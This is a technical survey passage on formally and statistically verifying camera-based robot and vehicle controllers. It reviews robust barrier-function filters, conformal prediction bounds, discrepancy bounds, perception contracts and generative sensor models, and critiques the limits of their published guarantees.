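Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway whose position and tilt were estimated by a network-like regression model trained on 800 camera images. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the robust filter, with ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, just over the bound assumed in the proof, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run.

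Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the method on a Segway, driving it at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from the origin, with h = 2 − position. A commercial tracking camera estimated the position, and they set the error bound to 0.4 m after comparing its estimates with motion-capture measurements. The real Segway crossed the line after 6.7 s with the ordinary filter, even though its estimated position stayed behind the line. With the robust filter, both stayed behind it.

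A Segway has limited torque and must tilt before it can slow down, so an action that looks safe now may leave no safe action a second later. Cosner and colleagues therefore added a *backup controller*, a simple controller that can bring the Segway upright within a small region they already knew to be safe. At each step, the filter simulates the backup controller for one second and accepts only actions that still allow it to bring the Segway upright in that region. The filter ran this calculation 250 times a second.

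The experiment convincingly demonstrates the failure and the repair, but it does not prove that the real machine is safe. Cosner and colleagues estimated some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest slope they found, and a steeper one may exist between the samples. They leave methods for determining these constants to future work.

### A learned allowance

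Tightening the condition with Lipschitz constants assumes that every part of it changes at its maximum rate in the worst direction, which can make a filter very conservative. In *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) instead look directly for an action that is safe in every state consistent with the estimate. In their simulations, this was less conservative than existing alternatives.

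This approach has a weakness in obstacle avoidance. If a pillar may be slightly left or slightly right of the robot's path, steering left is correct for some of the possible states and wrong for others. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found that filters of this kind had trouble choosing a side, so the robot reached the goal late or not at all. They propose a compromise that takes the worst case over all possible states for the system's own motion but evaluates the effect of the action only at the estimate. After choosing an action, the filter can check whether using only the estimate could have made a difference. If it could not, the action is provably safe.

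Their second filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a small neural network, which takes the estimate and its error bound and outputs the amount of tightening. Rober and colleagues train the network to copy the first filter, then adjust it on simulated runs, penalising safety violations, departures from the proposed action and unnecessary tightening. They tested both filters on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, using 1,000 runs per setting. At an error setting of 0.3, the ordinary filter broke a safety limit in 17.7% of runs, while the two new filters never did. Tan and colleagues' filter also had no violations, but it timed out in 2% of runs and took 45 ms per step, compared with 0.6 ms for the learned filter.

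In a hardware test, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot walked past two obstacles using its own odometry, which underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%. The researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in seven of ten trials with the ordinary filter and in all ten with the learned one. If the filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still occur with the ordinary filter about one time in ten by chance, so the simulations are stronger evidence.

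Rober and colleagues state that the learned filter has no formal guarantee, because the network may tighten too little outside its training data. The network is in effect a student of the first filter and, as with any student and teacher, evidence about the first filter does not automatically carry over to the network.

### Certifying the controller and the estimator together

All these filters need a separately supplied error bound. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by verifying the controller and the state estimator as one system. The estimator, called an *observer*, uses a model to predict the next state and a small network to correct the prediction with each new reading. The combined system has twice as many variables as the state-based version because it includes both the true state and the estimation error.

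The certificate is a *Lyapunov function*, a function V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and that shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Yang and colleagues train V, the controller and the observer together. They then look for the largest threshold ρ for which V provably shrinks wherever V < ρ within a chosen box of states. A verification program computes guaranteed bounds on the networks' outputs over the box, and cuts the box into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose. If it succeeds, every run that starts in the certified region stays there and converges to the target. When the region contains no unsafe states, this also proves safety.

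They certified two systems with incomplete sensing. One is a pendulum that must balance upright using only a measurement of its angle, with a motor limited to a third of the maximum torque gravity exerts. The other is a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane and holds its height using six lidar beams. No one had previously formally certified neural controllers of this kind without full state information.

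Verification took longer without the exact state: 94 seconds instead of 33 for the pendulum, and 8.9 hours instead of 1.1 for the quadrotor. The boxes that contain the certified regions were also smaller. The quadrotor's box allowed height deviations of 0.1 m and tilts of 36 degrees, compared with 0.75 m and 90 degrees with the exact state. These figures do not isolate the effect of sensing, because the state-based quadrotor also had to control its horizontal position and the state-based pendulum had a much stronger motor. Yang and colleagues do not compare the certified volumes under equal conditions.

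The guarantee assumes uncertainty only in the starting state and the first estimate, with no sensor noise or disturbances afterwards. The networks have two or three layers of eight neurons, and the largest system has eight variables. The lidar readings follow from a short formula, but no such formula exists for a camera. The method also produces new evidence for a new controller instead of transferring any from a state-based one, which is a good solution if the system is small enough.

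### Distilling the safety filter itself

A network that maps images straight to actions produces no state estimate for a filter to use. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second network to do the filtering. It receives three recent colour images, the robot's speed and the proposed action, and it outputs a corrected action. It was trained to imitate a conventional barrier filter that runs in a photorealistic reconstruction of the place where the robot will drive and has access to the exact positions of the robot, the obstacles and a walking person.

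Since a student cannot copy reactions to things it cannot see, Yoo and colleagues restrict the teacher's input. The teacher considers walls and furniture only where they are in the camera's field of view, and considers the person only if at least one of the student's three images was taken with the person in view. If the person has since left the view, the teacher assumes that they kept moving at the velocity they had when last in view.

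That velocity is wrong if the person has sped up or turned, so the teacher subtracts a margin from its barrier value. The margin is a chosen factor times the uncertainty in h caused by the uncertainty in velocity. It is larger when the robot would cross directly ahead of the person, because people change pace more readily than direction. The formula resembles one that would limit the probability of a violation if the errors were normally distributed, but Yoo and colleagues say they use it as a margin, not as a probabilistic guarantee. They also keep the assumed uncertainty constant however long the person has been out of view, to prevent the robot from becoming too cautious.

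Most proposed actions in the training data are already safe, so a student could achieve a low average error by passing every action through unchanged. To counter this, Yoo and colleagues replaced the proposed action in each recorded situation with random alternatives and had the teacher correct each one. They drew extra alternatives near the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. This *relabelling* expanded about 1.5 million samples per location to 12 million without further simulation. The student also had to predict from the images alone whether a person was in view, which made it less likely to ignore the images.

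The researchers tested the filter with three navigation controllers in three locations. In each row below, the simulated figures are averages over 900 runs, and the real ones come from 90 runs.

| Filter | Hit a fixed obstacle | Hit a person | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: none | 25.4% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Simulation: teacher | 1.2% | 7.3% | 14.7% |
| Simulation: teacher without velocity margin | 0.6% | 12.1% | 12.8% |
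| Simulation: student | 3.1% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Simulation: student without velocity margin | 1.9% | 15.3% | 9.2% |
| Real robot: none | 24% | 32% | 2% |
| Real robot: student | 10% | 11% | 10% |

The student cut collisions on the real robot from 51 to 19 in 90 runs, with people who had not appeared in the training data. The effect of the velocity margin also carried over from the teacher to the student, since removing the margin from the teacher increased collisions with people by about the same amount for both. Relabelling by itself lowered the student's share of collision-free runs from 83.6% to 81.6%. It helped only in combination with data from all three navigation controllers, and the two together raised the share to 86.1%.

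A barrier filter prevents all collisions when its assumptions hold, but the teacher itself collided in 8.5% of simulated runs, so it had no safety guarantee to transfer. The restrictions that make the teacher easier to copy probably contributed to these collisions, because a person can approach from outside the camera's view or change pace by more than the margin covers.

Even with a flawless teacher, the student would have no safety guarantee. The teacher solves an optimisation problem with the safety condition as a constraint, but the student only predicts the solution, and nothing checks at run time that its output satisfies the condition. Yoo and colleagues also discarded samples for which the teacher's optimisation did not reach a solution, so the student has no training examples for situations in which the constraints conflict, which may well be the most dangerous ones.

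The student filter therefore needs its own validation, on the real robot as well as in simulation. The real robot hit people about as often as the simulated one, but it hit fixed obstacles three times as often.

### Where a margin gives no protection

The filters with proofs all require a known upper bound on the sensor error, which is rarely available for neural networks that process camera images. Suppose the range estimate is within 0.5 m in almost every image but 10 m too long in one image out of 10,000. To cover that image, the vehicle would have to brake at 22 m every time. If the bound excludes that image, the proof no longer holds. Dean and colleagues note that machine-learning theory mostly concerns average error, while their proof needs a bound at every point.

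An error bound that holds at first can also become too small as errors accumulate. With odometry that underestimates distance by up to 18%, the error can exceed 0.4 m after little more than two metres of travel. Rober and colleagues had to increase their error bound during each trial to cover the growing error.

Even when the bound is correct, the tightened condition may have no solution. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s with a true h of 0.3 m, which is still safe, but the estimate is 0.5 m too short. The estimated h is then −0.2 m, and the filter subtracts another 0.5 m. The condition now requires braking at 5.35 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². Full braking is obviously the best response here, but the best response may be unclear in other cases, such as when a robot is between two people.

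Programmers usually handle this by letting the optimiser break the constraint at a high penalty, which keeps the software running but gives up the guarantee. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) keep the guarantee by extending the backup-controller method. They surround the predicted escape route with an envelope that contains every path the true state could take, given the estimation error. If the whole envelope is safe, the machine always has at least one safe action within its limits. The earlier Segway method allowed for error in the current state but not for its effect on the prediction. The new guarantee assumes bounded sensor noise and an exact model of the machine's motion, and the researchers have tested the method in simulation.

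Missed objects are a more basic problem. An error radius describes how far a detected pedestrian may be from the estimated position. If the camera network fails to detect the pedestrian, there is no estimated position and no barrier function for that person, so the filter has no constraint to tighten. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that classical barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment. Engineers can partly compensate by treating the edge of the visible area as an obstacle. In the braking example, the filter would then permit 10 m/s only with at least 12.5 m of clear view. This protects against stationary objects beyond the edge, but not against a pedestrian in plain sight whom the network has missed.

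### Shielding with a set of possible states

Some perception errors are better described by a list of possible states than by a radius around the estimate. For example, a network's output may indicate that an aircraft is almost certainly either on the centreline or one lane-width to the left. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) builds a filter that uses such lists. It constructs them with *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on past samples to set a bound that the error on a new sample from the same distribution meets with a chosen probability. Here, the method replaces the network's single guess with a set of states that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability.

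The filter, called a *shield*, works with a finite number of states and actions. For each state and action, a program computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps, assuming exact perception and the safest possible later choices. The shield permits the action in that state if this probability is at most a limit λ. At run time, it allows only actions permitted in every state of the predicted set. Designing the shield requires a model of how the vehicle moves, but not of how the camera produces images.

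Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot standing in for an aircraft that follows a taxiway's centreline. The robot's position and heading are grouped into 15 states, and it can go straight, left or right. Conformal prediction generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway than a shield that relied on the network's single estimate. But a higher coverage probability produces larger sets of possible states, which leave fewer actions that are safe in every state in the set. At 99% and above, the robot often got stuck with no permitted action, so it completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield. At 95% it rarely got stuck and completed more. A taxiing aircraft with no permitted action can stop and call for help, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

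The numerical guarantees weaken over many steps. For a shield with exact perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the system starts safe and never gets stuck. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, the bound on failure within 30 steps is 96%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a λ of about one in 30,000. Coverage also applies to one reading at a time. If errors were independent, sets with 95% coverage would contain the true state at every step in only 21% of 30-step runs, and sets with 99.5% coverage would do so in 86%.

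Scarbro and colleagues prove no such bound for imperfect perception. They calibrated the prediction sets on images from random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded robot visits some positions far more often than others, so the 95% coverage may not hold where the robot drives. They suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield running, recomputing the sets and repeating the process, but each round changes the shield and therefore the positions the robot visits. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

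## Bounding how far the sensor-based controller departs from the validated one

When a network maps images directly to actions, engineers can measure how far its behaviour departs from that of a verified controller, even though there is no state estimate to which they could add an error margin.

In the braking example, the exact-state proof shows that the teacher's vehicle stops 1 m before the obstacle. Suppose the student's vehicle starts from the same place and always stays within 0.6 m of where the teacher's would be at that moment. Engineers can then enlarge the teacher's reachable set by 0.6 m at every instant, so that it also contains the student's vehicle. The enlarged set ends 0.4 m short of the obstacle, so the student is safe, even though nobody has analysed its network. The 0.6 m is a *discrepancy bound*, an upper limit on how far two controllers' actions or trajectories differ.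 The hard part is finding a bound that also holds for runs nobody has simulated.

### A small stand-in for the image controller

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to three standard control problems: an inverted pendulum, an underpowered car that must climb a hill, and a cart that balances a pole. The controllers take in a camera image and the system's velocity, and have at least ten convolutional layers. Reachability software cannot handle such controllers, which have thousands of pixel inputs.

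In this project the image controller came first, so Geng and colleagues distil in the opposite direction from usual. They train a small state-based network, with two layers of 20 neurons, to imitate the image controller. The software analyses this network, which never drives the machine. The method has five steps.

1. Training. The researchers run the image controller from random starting states, record the exact states and the actions, and train the stand-in to reproduce the actions. Training also keeps down the stand-in's Lipschitz constant, because steep networks make the computed reachable sets looser. When the two goals conflict, each update reduces the imitation error in a direction that leaves the steepness roughly unchanged.

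2. Reachability. A program called POLAR encloses the stand-in's possible actions in a polynomial plus an error interval. It combines this with the equations of motion to compute a reachable set for every time step.

3. Discrepancy. The researchers start both controllers from the same state and compare the two runs. The *trajectory discrepancy* is the largest distance between the two systems at any one step. The *action discrepancy* is the largest difference between the two controllers' actions at any one step.

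4. Inflation. With a trajectory bound, they push the boundary of every reachable set outwards by that amount. With an action bound, they widen the range of possible actions at every step and let the software work out the consequences.

5. Splitting. In some regions of starting states the simulated runs succeed but the enlarged sets fail the check. If the discrepancy is too large there, the researchers divide the region and train a separate stand-in for each part. If the reachable sets are too loose, they retrain for a lower Lipschitz constant.

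Action bounds usually give larger sets than trajectory bounds because the software must apply the worst error at every step. If the student's braking may differ from the teacher's by up to 0.3 m/s², the software applies that error throughout the two-second stop, which adds 0.6 m. The actual errors might alternate in sign and nearly cancel, and a trajectory bound would account for that.

When a verified state-based teacher already exists, engineers can skip the training step, compare the student with the teacher directly, and take the reachable sets from the existing proof. However, they can no longer shape the stand-in to suit the software. A teacher trained only for reward may be too large or too steep to analyse, and engineers have to accept whatever discrepancy remains after distillation.

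The direct comparison fails for the parked van described earlier. The teacher steers round the van and the student drives into it, so the discrepancy is a metre or more and the enlarged set includes the collision. A stand-in distilled from the student would also steer into the van, so its discrepancy would be small and its reachable set would clearly show the collision. However, this analysis would no longer use the teacher's proof. A sensible compromise is to use the teacher wherever the discrepancy is small and train stand-ins for the remaining regions. For students with a memory, the comparison must also cover the stored readings.

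### Why the 58th smallest discrepancy

Finding the true maximum discrepancy would mean solving an optimisation problem over all possible images. Geng and colleagues instead use conformal prediction. In each region they draw 60 random starting states, run both controllers from each one, and keep a single number per run, the largest discrepancy at any step. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest and use the one with rank

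r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the bound. Here k is the number of runs, α is the allowed probability of error, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 runs and an allowed error of 5%, 61 × 0.95 is 57.95, so the bound is the 58th smallest discrepancy.

This works because the discrepancy of a new run, drawn in the same way as the first 60, is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the sorted list. The chance that it is among the first 58 is therefore 58/61, or 95.1%. This holds for any networks and any distribution of errors.

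It does require the runs to be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Steps within a run are not exchangeable, because an error at one step tends to persist at the next, so the method keeps one number for each run. Scoring whole runs also avoids the loss of coverage over many steps that weakened the taxiing robot's shield.

The formula also determines how many runs are necessary. With 18 runs, the bound would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 discrepancies, so there is no finite bound. With 19 runs, the bound is the largest discrepancy, so a single unusual run can make it too large to be useful. With 60 runs, the two largest discrepancies no longer affect the bound.

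The 95% is an average over all the calibration samples an engineer might draw, but the engineer has only one, which may happen to contain unusually easy runs. For 60 runs, the standard formula for this variation implies that the bound covers less than 95% of new runs in about 42% of calibrations, and less than 90% in about 5% of them.

### Results on three small systems

To evaluate the method, Geng and colleagues divided the starting states into small cells and simulated ten runs of the image controller from each. They counted a cell as truly safe if all ten runs ended in the goal set. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that each method verified. For the noisy columns, they used the trajectory bound and added random noise to the state before the simulator rendered the image.

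| System | Conformal prediction alone | Action bound | Trajectory bound | Trajectory bound, light noise | Trajectory bound, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 40.5% | 79.4% | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 26.6% | 72.1% | 68.0% | 41.9% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.1% | 62.5% |

Combining a trajectory bound with reachability analysis verified more safe cells than conformal prediction alone on all three systems. Splitting the starting states also helped. With a single stand-in controller for all the pendulum's starting states, the trajectory method verified only 46.6% of the safe cells and the action method 6.0%.

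*Precision*, the share of verified cells that were truly safe, matters more for safety. It was 97.9% for the trajectory method on the mountain car and above 99.8% on the other two systems, where the target was 95%. Noisier images led the method to verify fewer cells but hardly changed its precision.

These systems are very small, with two to four state variables. The safety check was also fairly simple, since it covered only whether the system was in the goal set at the end of the run.

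### What the guarantee covers

The measured precision is stronger evidence for the method than the proof, which has a gap. The discrepancy bound is defined so that the run from a single randomly drawn start stays within it with probability at least 95%. *Bridging Dimensions* claims in its main theorem that the enlarged tube contains the image controller's entire *reachable tube* with the same 95% probability. The reachable tube is the sequence of reachable sets over all time steps, so it contains every run from every start in the region. The proof relies on the assertion that the confidence for a random trajectory also holds for the set of all trajectories, which does not follow.

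Suppose glare blinds the camera in 1% of a region's starting states, and the machine leaves the enlarged tube whenever it starts in one of them. In all other starting states, the two controllers agree almost perfectly. The 58th smallest of 60 discrepancies is then tiny unless at least three of the 60 random starts have glare, which happens in about 2% of calibrations. In the other 98%, the enlarged tube fails to contain the image controller's tube, but the definition still holds comfortably because a random start avoids glare 99% of the time.

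The definition supports a weaker conclusion, that a run from a random start in the region is safe with probability at least 95% if the enlarged tube lies entirely within the safe set. Plain testing gives much the same result, since 60 runs without a failure put the failure probability below about 5% with 95% confidence. The tube's advantage is that engineers can check it against tighter safety limits without new runs, as long as changing the limits does not alter what the camera shows.

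The conclusion also applies to the region as a whole, not to each cell in it. A calibration region for the pendulum contains 625 small cells. The permitted 5% could all fall in the same 31 cells, and the method might still report those cells as safe.

The researchers' proof also has a gap where it combines regions. It takes the union of the events "the tube for this region is contained", which means that at least one region's tube is contained, but the theorem needs all of them to be contained. Even if each of the pendulum's 64 regions had a valid and independent 95% guarantee, the probability that all 64 held would be only about 4%. One way to reach 95% jointly is to divide the allowed 5% error by 64, which gives about 0.08% per region. Each region would then need at least 1,279 runs, or about 82,000 in total, while the researchers used 3,840.

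None of this affects the claim about one random run. Each run starts in only one region, so if the error is at most 5% in every region, it is at most 5% overall. An engineer needs the larger number of runs only to claim that every listed region is safe. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification, and suggest that an exhaustive comparison of the two networks might eventually replace sampling.

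The theory also assumes that each state produces exactly one image. In the loop equation from the first section, this fixes ξ, so the lighting and weather never vary. Delayed images violate the assumption because they depend on an earlier state. The noise experiment relaxes the assumption only slightly, because rendering the scene from a slightly wrong state moves objects in the image but never produces fog or glare.

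Conformal prediction can be used with varying images. If engineers draw the weather and lighting at random for each calibration run, the bound covers new runs drawn in the same way. However, the bound holds only on average over conditions. If 3% of the calibration runs are foggy, a student that crashes in all of them can easily pass. In a place where 20% of runs are foggy, the same student would crash in one run out of five.

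### Error bounds that depend on the state

Many machines have a separate perception network that estimates the few numbers the controller needs. Engineers can then bound the error of the estimate and reuse the controller's equations in the reachability analysis. A single worst-case bound tends to make the reachable sets too large, because perception error varies a lot. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this error often varies with the state. For example, images blur more at high speed.

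The researchers started from a neural controller for the mountain car that earlier work had verified with exact position and velocity. They replaced the exact position with an estimate from a neural network that processes camera images, but kept the exact velocity because a single image does not show speed. The network was trained on images with varying contrast, but the researchers blurred the images in the test runs. The resulting error was much larger in some parts of the track than in others.

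Existing methods reduce the problem by using a different error bound for each time step. These bounds are still looser than necessary when the error depends on position. For example, cars that start in different places reach a stretch where the error is large at different times, so the bound has to be large at all of those times, even for a car that has already passed the stretch. A *state-dependent bound* is large only while the car is in that stretch.

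Waite and colleagues divide the track into regions and bound the perception error in each one. For each calibration run and region, they record the largest perception error while the car was in that region, then apply the conformal rule to these maxima. A run passes through several regions and could exceed the bound in any of them, so the probabilities of exceeding a bound add up. With seven regions and an overall allowance of 5%, each region gets about 0.7%. If all 1,500 calibration runs visit a region, its bound is the 1,491st smallest of the recorded maxima.

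More regions therefore allow the bounds to fit the error more closely but make each bound stricter. A *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far, chooses the region boundaries. It gives more weight to regions the car visits often and to errors early in the run, which have longer to grow.

On a track 1.8 units long, a single bound for all positions produced reachable sets up to 0.939 units wide. Seven equal regions reduced this to 0.203 and seven optimised regions to 0.115. The time-based method produced sets up to 0.225 units wide.

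Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to regions in several dimensions and let the regions have unequal shares of the 5%. They also tuned the time-based method more carefully, which narrowed its widest set to 0.177. Summed over all 90 steps, the widths came to 4.36 for the best state-dependent result and 5.51 for the best time-based one. The smaller sets took 256 hours of computation instead of 48, because a reachable set that overlaps two regions splits into two branches that the software must follow separately. With only two or three regions, the state-dependent sets were larger than those of the best time-based method.

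Their other test used a model of a tenth-scale racing car taking a corner between walls. A network and a particle filter (an estimator that tracks many possible positions at once) used 21 lidar distances to estimate how far the car was from its planned path. State-dependent bounds improved on time-based ones by much less in this test. They reduced the total area of the reachable sets from 2.47 m² to 2.46 m² and increased the verified distance from the nearest wall from 20 cm to 21 cm.

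Much of this is probably due to the controller, which always steers fully to one side, depending on the sign of the estimated error. Whenever the sign is uncertain, the reachable set splits, and the number of branches grows exponentially. Geng and colleagues therefore merge branches that lie close together. With at most 25 branches, the verified distance from the wall fell to 9 cm. With 100 branches, it returned to 21 cm, and the computation took 109 hours.

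Both papers state their guarantee for one random run, which is what conformal prediction supports. In the racing test, the state-dependent bounds held for the whole run in at least 96.6% of the 2,000 test runs. This exceeds the 95% target because the method adds up the regions' error probabilities as if they never overlapped. On the mountain car, the figure was between 94.7% and 96.1%, about what random variation would produce.

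Calibration must use the same controller and conditions as deployment. The mountain car's bounds held with blurred images because the calibration runs also used blurred images. A new controller would visit different states and need new calibration runs, even with the same camera and perception network. Waite and colleagues leave to future work the step from simulation or a test laboratory to the deployed system.

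### Perception contracts

Engineers can start from the control proof to find how much perception error the controller tolerates, instead of measuring the error first. With no delay, the braking rule avoids a collision as long as the camera network overestimates the distance by less than 1 m. A network that never overestimates by more than 0.8 m is therefore accurate enough, even if it often underestimates.

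A *perception contract* makes this precise. For each true state, it gives a set of perceived values that perception may output, and it must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the perception system's output lies in the permitted set.
- Correctness: the closed loop meets its safety requirement for every possible choice of permitted values.

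If both conditions hold and the contract covers every state the machine can reach, the machine is safe. A perception team can test conformance on labelled images, while a control team proves correctness without a model of the camera. Larger permitted sets are easier for the network to meet but make the safety proof harder.

Some earlier work derived the weakest sufficient assumption about perception from the safety requirement alone. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) also uses data from the perception network. Its algorithm samples states and environments, fits the typical perceived value for each state, and sets a radius around it large enough to include a chosen share of the samples. It then computes the reachable sets that this contract allows. If a set lies partly outside the safe region, the algorithm splits the starting states, removes the environments where perception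 is worst, and fits a new contract. It stops when the proof succeeds or when a reachable set lies entirely outside the safe region, which indicates a counterexample.

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a measured share can be from the true one:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated gap between the two shares and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, n is about 34,500.

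The first case study is a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. It starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and must stay within a series of shrinking boxes. One network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angles. Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 refinements, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions under which the proof succeeded.

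The set had an irregular shape that a human tester might not have guessed. In normal ambient light, the algorithm excluded a range of sun angles at which glare hid the runway markings. In dimmer ambient light, it accepted the same angles because the sun provided the missing light. The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings under approved conditions and violated it in eight out of ten under excluded conditions. For a different set of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it failed.

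In the second study, a drone flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulator with varying fog and light. After 23 refinements, the algorithm approved a small range of conditions around clear air and bright light. All 20 simulated flights in that range were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it were unsafe.

This is an impressive way to find the operating conditions in which a vision system works, but it has a serious weakness as a proof of safety. The theorem requires every reading to conform, and the researchers aimed for only 90% in the landing study and 70% in the drone study. In the simulated landings, 98.6% of readings conformed, but each landing had about 1,000 readings, so an average landing broke the contract about 14 times. The aircraft left the computed reachable set in only one of the 30 landings, presumably because a single bad estimate rarely moves an aircraft far.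 The best evidence of safety is therefore the simulations, and 30 landings without a failure only put the failure rate below about 10%.

Conformal bounds for whole runs avoid this problem by counting a run as a failure if any reading exceeds its bound. Both methods depend on the sampling distribution. Li and colleagues state that their conformance results hold only if the states and environments in deployment follow the same distribution as the samples.

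### Using the contract while the machine runs

A perception contract starts from the true state, which the deployed machine does not know, so an *inverse perception contract* uses the sensor reading to give a set of values that should contain the true one. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested one on a real quadcopter. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high at a landing pad whose position it could estimate only with its camera.

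A small network trained on 5,000 measurements outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. If the ellipsoid fits inside the box, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise, it flies to the edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. The quadcopter landed safely in all ten trials, while the same program without the learned ellipsoid failed in nine. A motion-capture system provided the quadcopter's own position, so the test still relied on some privileged state.

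A further test shows that changing one software setting can invalidate such a contract. Most of the perception error came from the camera images lagging behind the motion-capture data. Sun and colleagues trained the network with a camera buffer of one image, and the true position then lay outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. This rose to 11.05% when they used a buffer of five images with the same camera and network.

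*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the same idea to correct a car's perception as it drives. The car follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane in the CARLA simulator. One network detects the vehicle ahead and another detects the lane markings. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, then produces many possible true states for each reading. The software selects the riskiest state, for example the one with the shortest gap to the vehicle ahead, and gives the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would produce in that state.

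The researchers tested three controllers on three roads in six kinds of weather, for a total of 54 scenarios. With exact state information, the car was safe in all 54. With the real perception networks, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios but crashed or left its lane in all 45 with rain, fog or darkness. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish than with exact information.

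Miao and colleagues found in the logs of each of the other 12 that the true state had at some point been outside the set of possible states. On new data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but their theorem again assumes 100%.

The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This is reasonable for braking, since braking hard enough for a 10 m gap is also safe with a 15 m gap, but it is not true of steering. If the car may be near either edge of its lane, choosing the riskiest state means choosing one edge, and the car then steers away from that edge and possibly across the other.

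## Verifying the sensor-based controller with a model of the camera

Engineers can verify the student directly when it differs too much from its teacher for a discrepancy bound to help. They lose the earlier evidence about the teacher but can still use the definition of an unsafe state, the equations of motion and the set of starting states.

The camera remains the difficulty because there is no formula for it. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that even the requirement is hard to write down. The set of all images that show a car five metres ahead has no mathematical definition, since an image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else in view. A definition is possible if the set is limited to the images that one particular network can generate for that distance.

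Engineers therefore train a *sensor model*, g(s, z), usually a generative network, to produce the image a camera would take in state s. The inputs z, called *latents*, account for differences between images taken in the same state. Combining the sensor model with the controller gives a network, u(g(s, z)), whose only inputs are the state and the latents. Software for verifying state-based controllers can analyse this network by treating each latent as another input that can take any value in a given range. A successful proof covers every permitted starting state and every image the model can generate along the way.

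### An aircraft on a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, using a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. A network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The researchers collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200 m stretch of runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels, so the controller's input is 128 numbers.

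Their sensor model is a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from recorded ones. Each improves by competing with the other. The generator's two latent variables mainly represent the aircraft's position along the runway, which changes how much of a centreline dash is visible. The verification software needed a simpler type of network, so the researchers distilled the generator into a smaller one. When they instead trained the small network against the discriminator, it generated only images from between the dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered views of them.

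Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the software bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all latents, then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could be in next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these steps from it leads off the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline.

The proof succeeded for every starting position on the runway as long as the heading error was fairly small. It was inconclusive for cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. For all starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there.

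The latents originally ranged from −1 to 1. After the first verification runs, the researchers found that the generator often produced distorted images near the ends of this range, so they cut it to ±0.8. The cut was reasonable, but it removed 36% of the latent combinations and shows that engineers choose which images a proof covers. To check this choice, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce in the same state. The cut hardly changed these distances. However, the check used only the training images, so it provides no evidence about rain or another runway.

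### Removing impossible combinations

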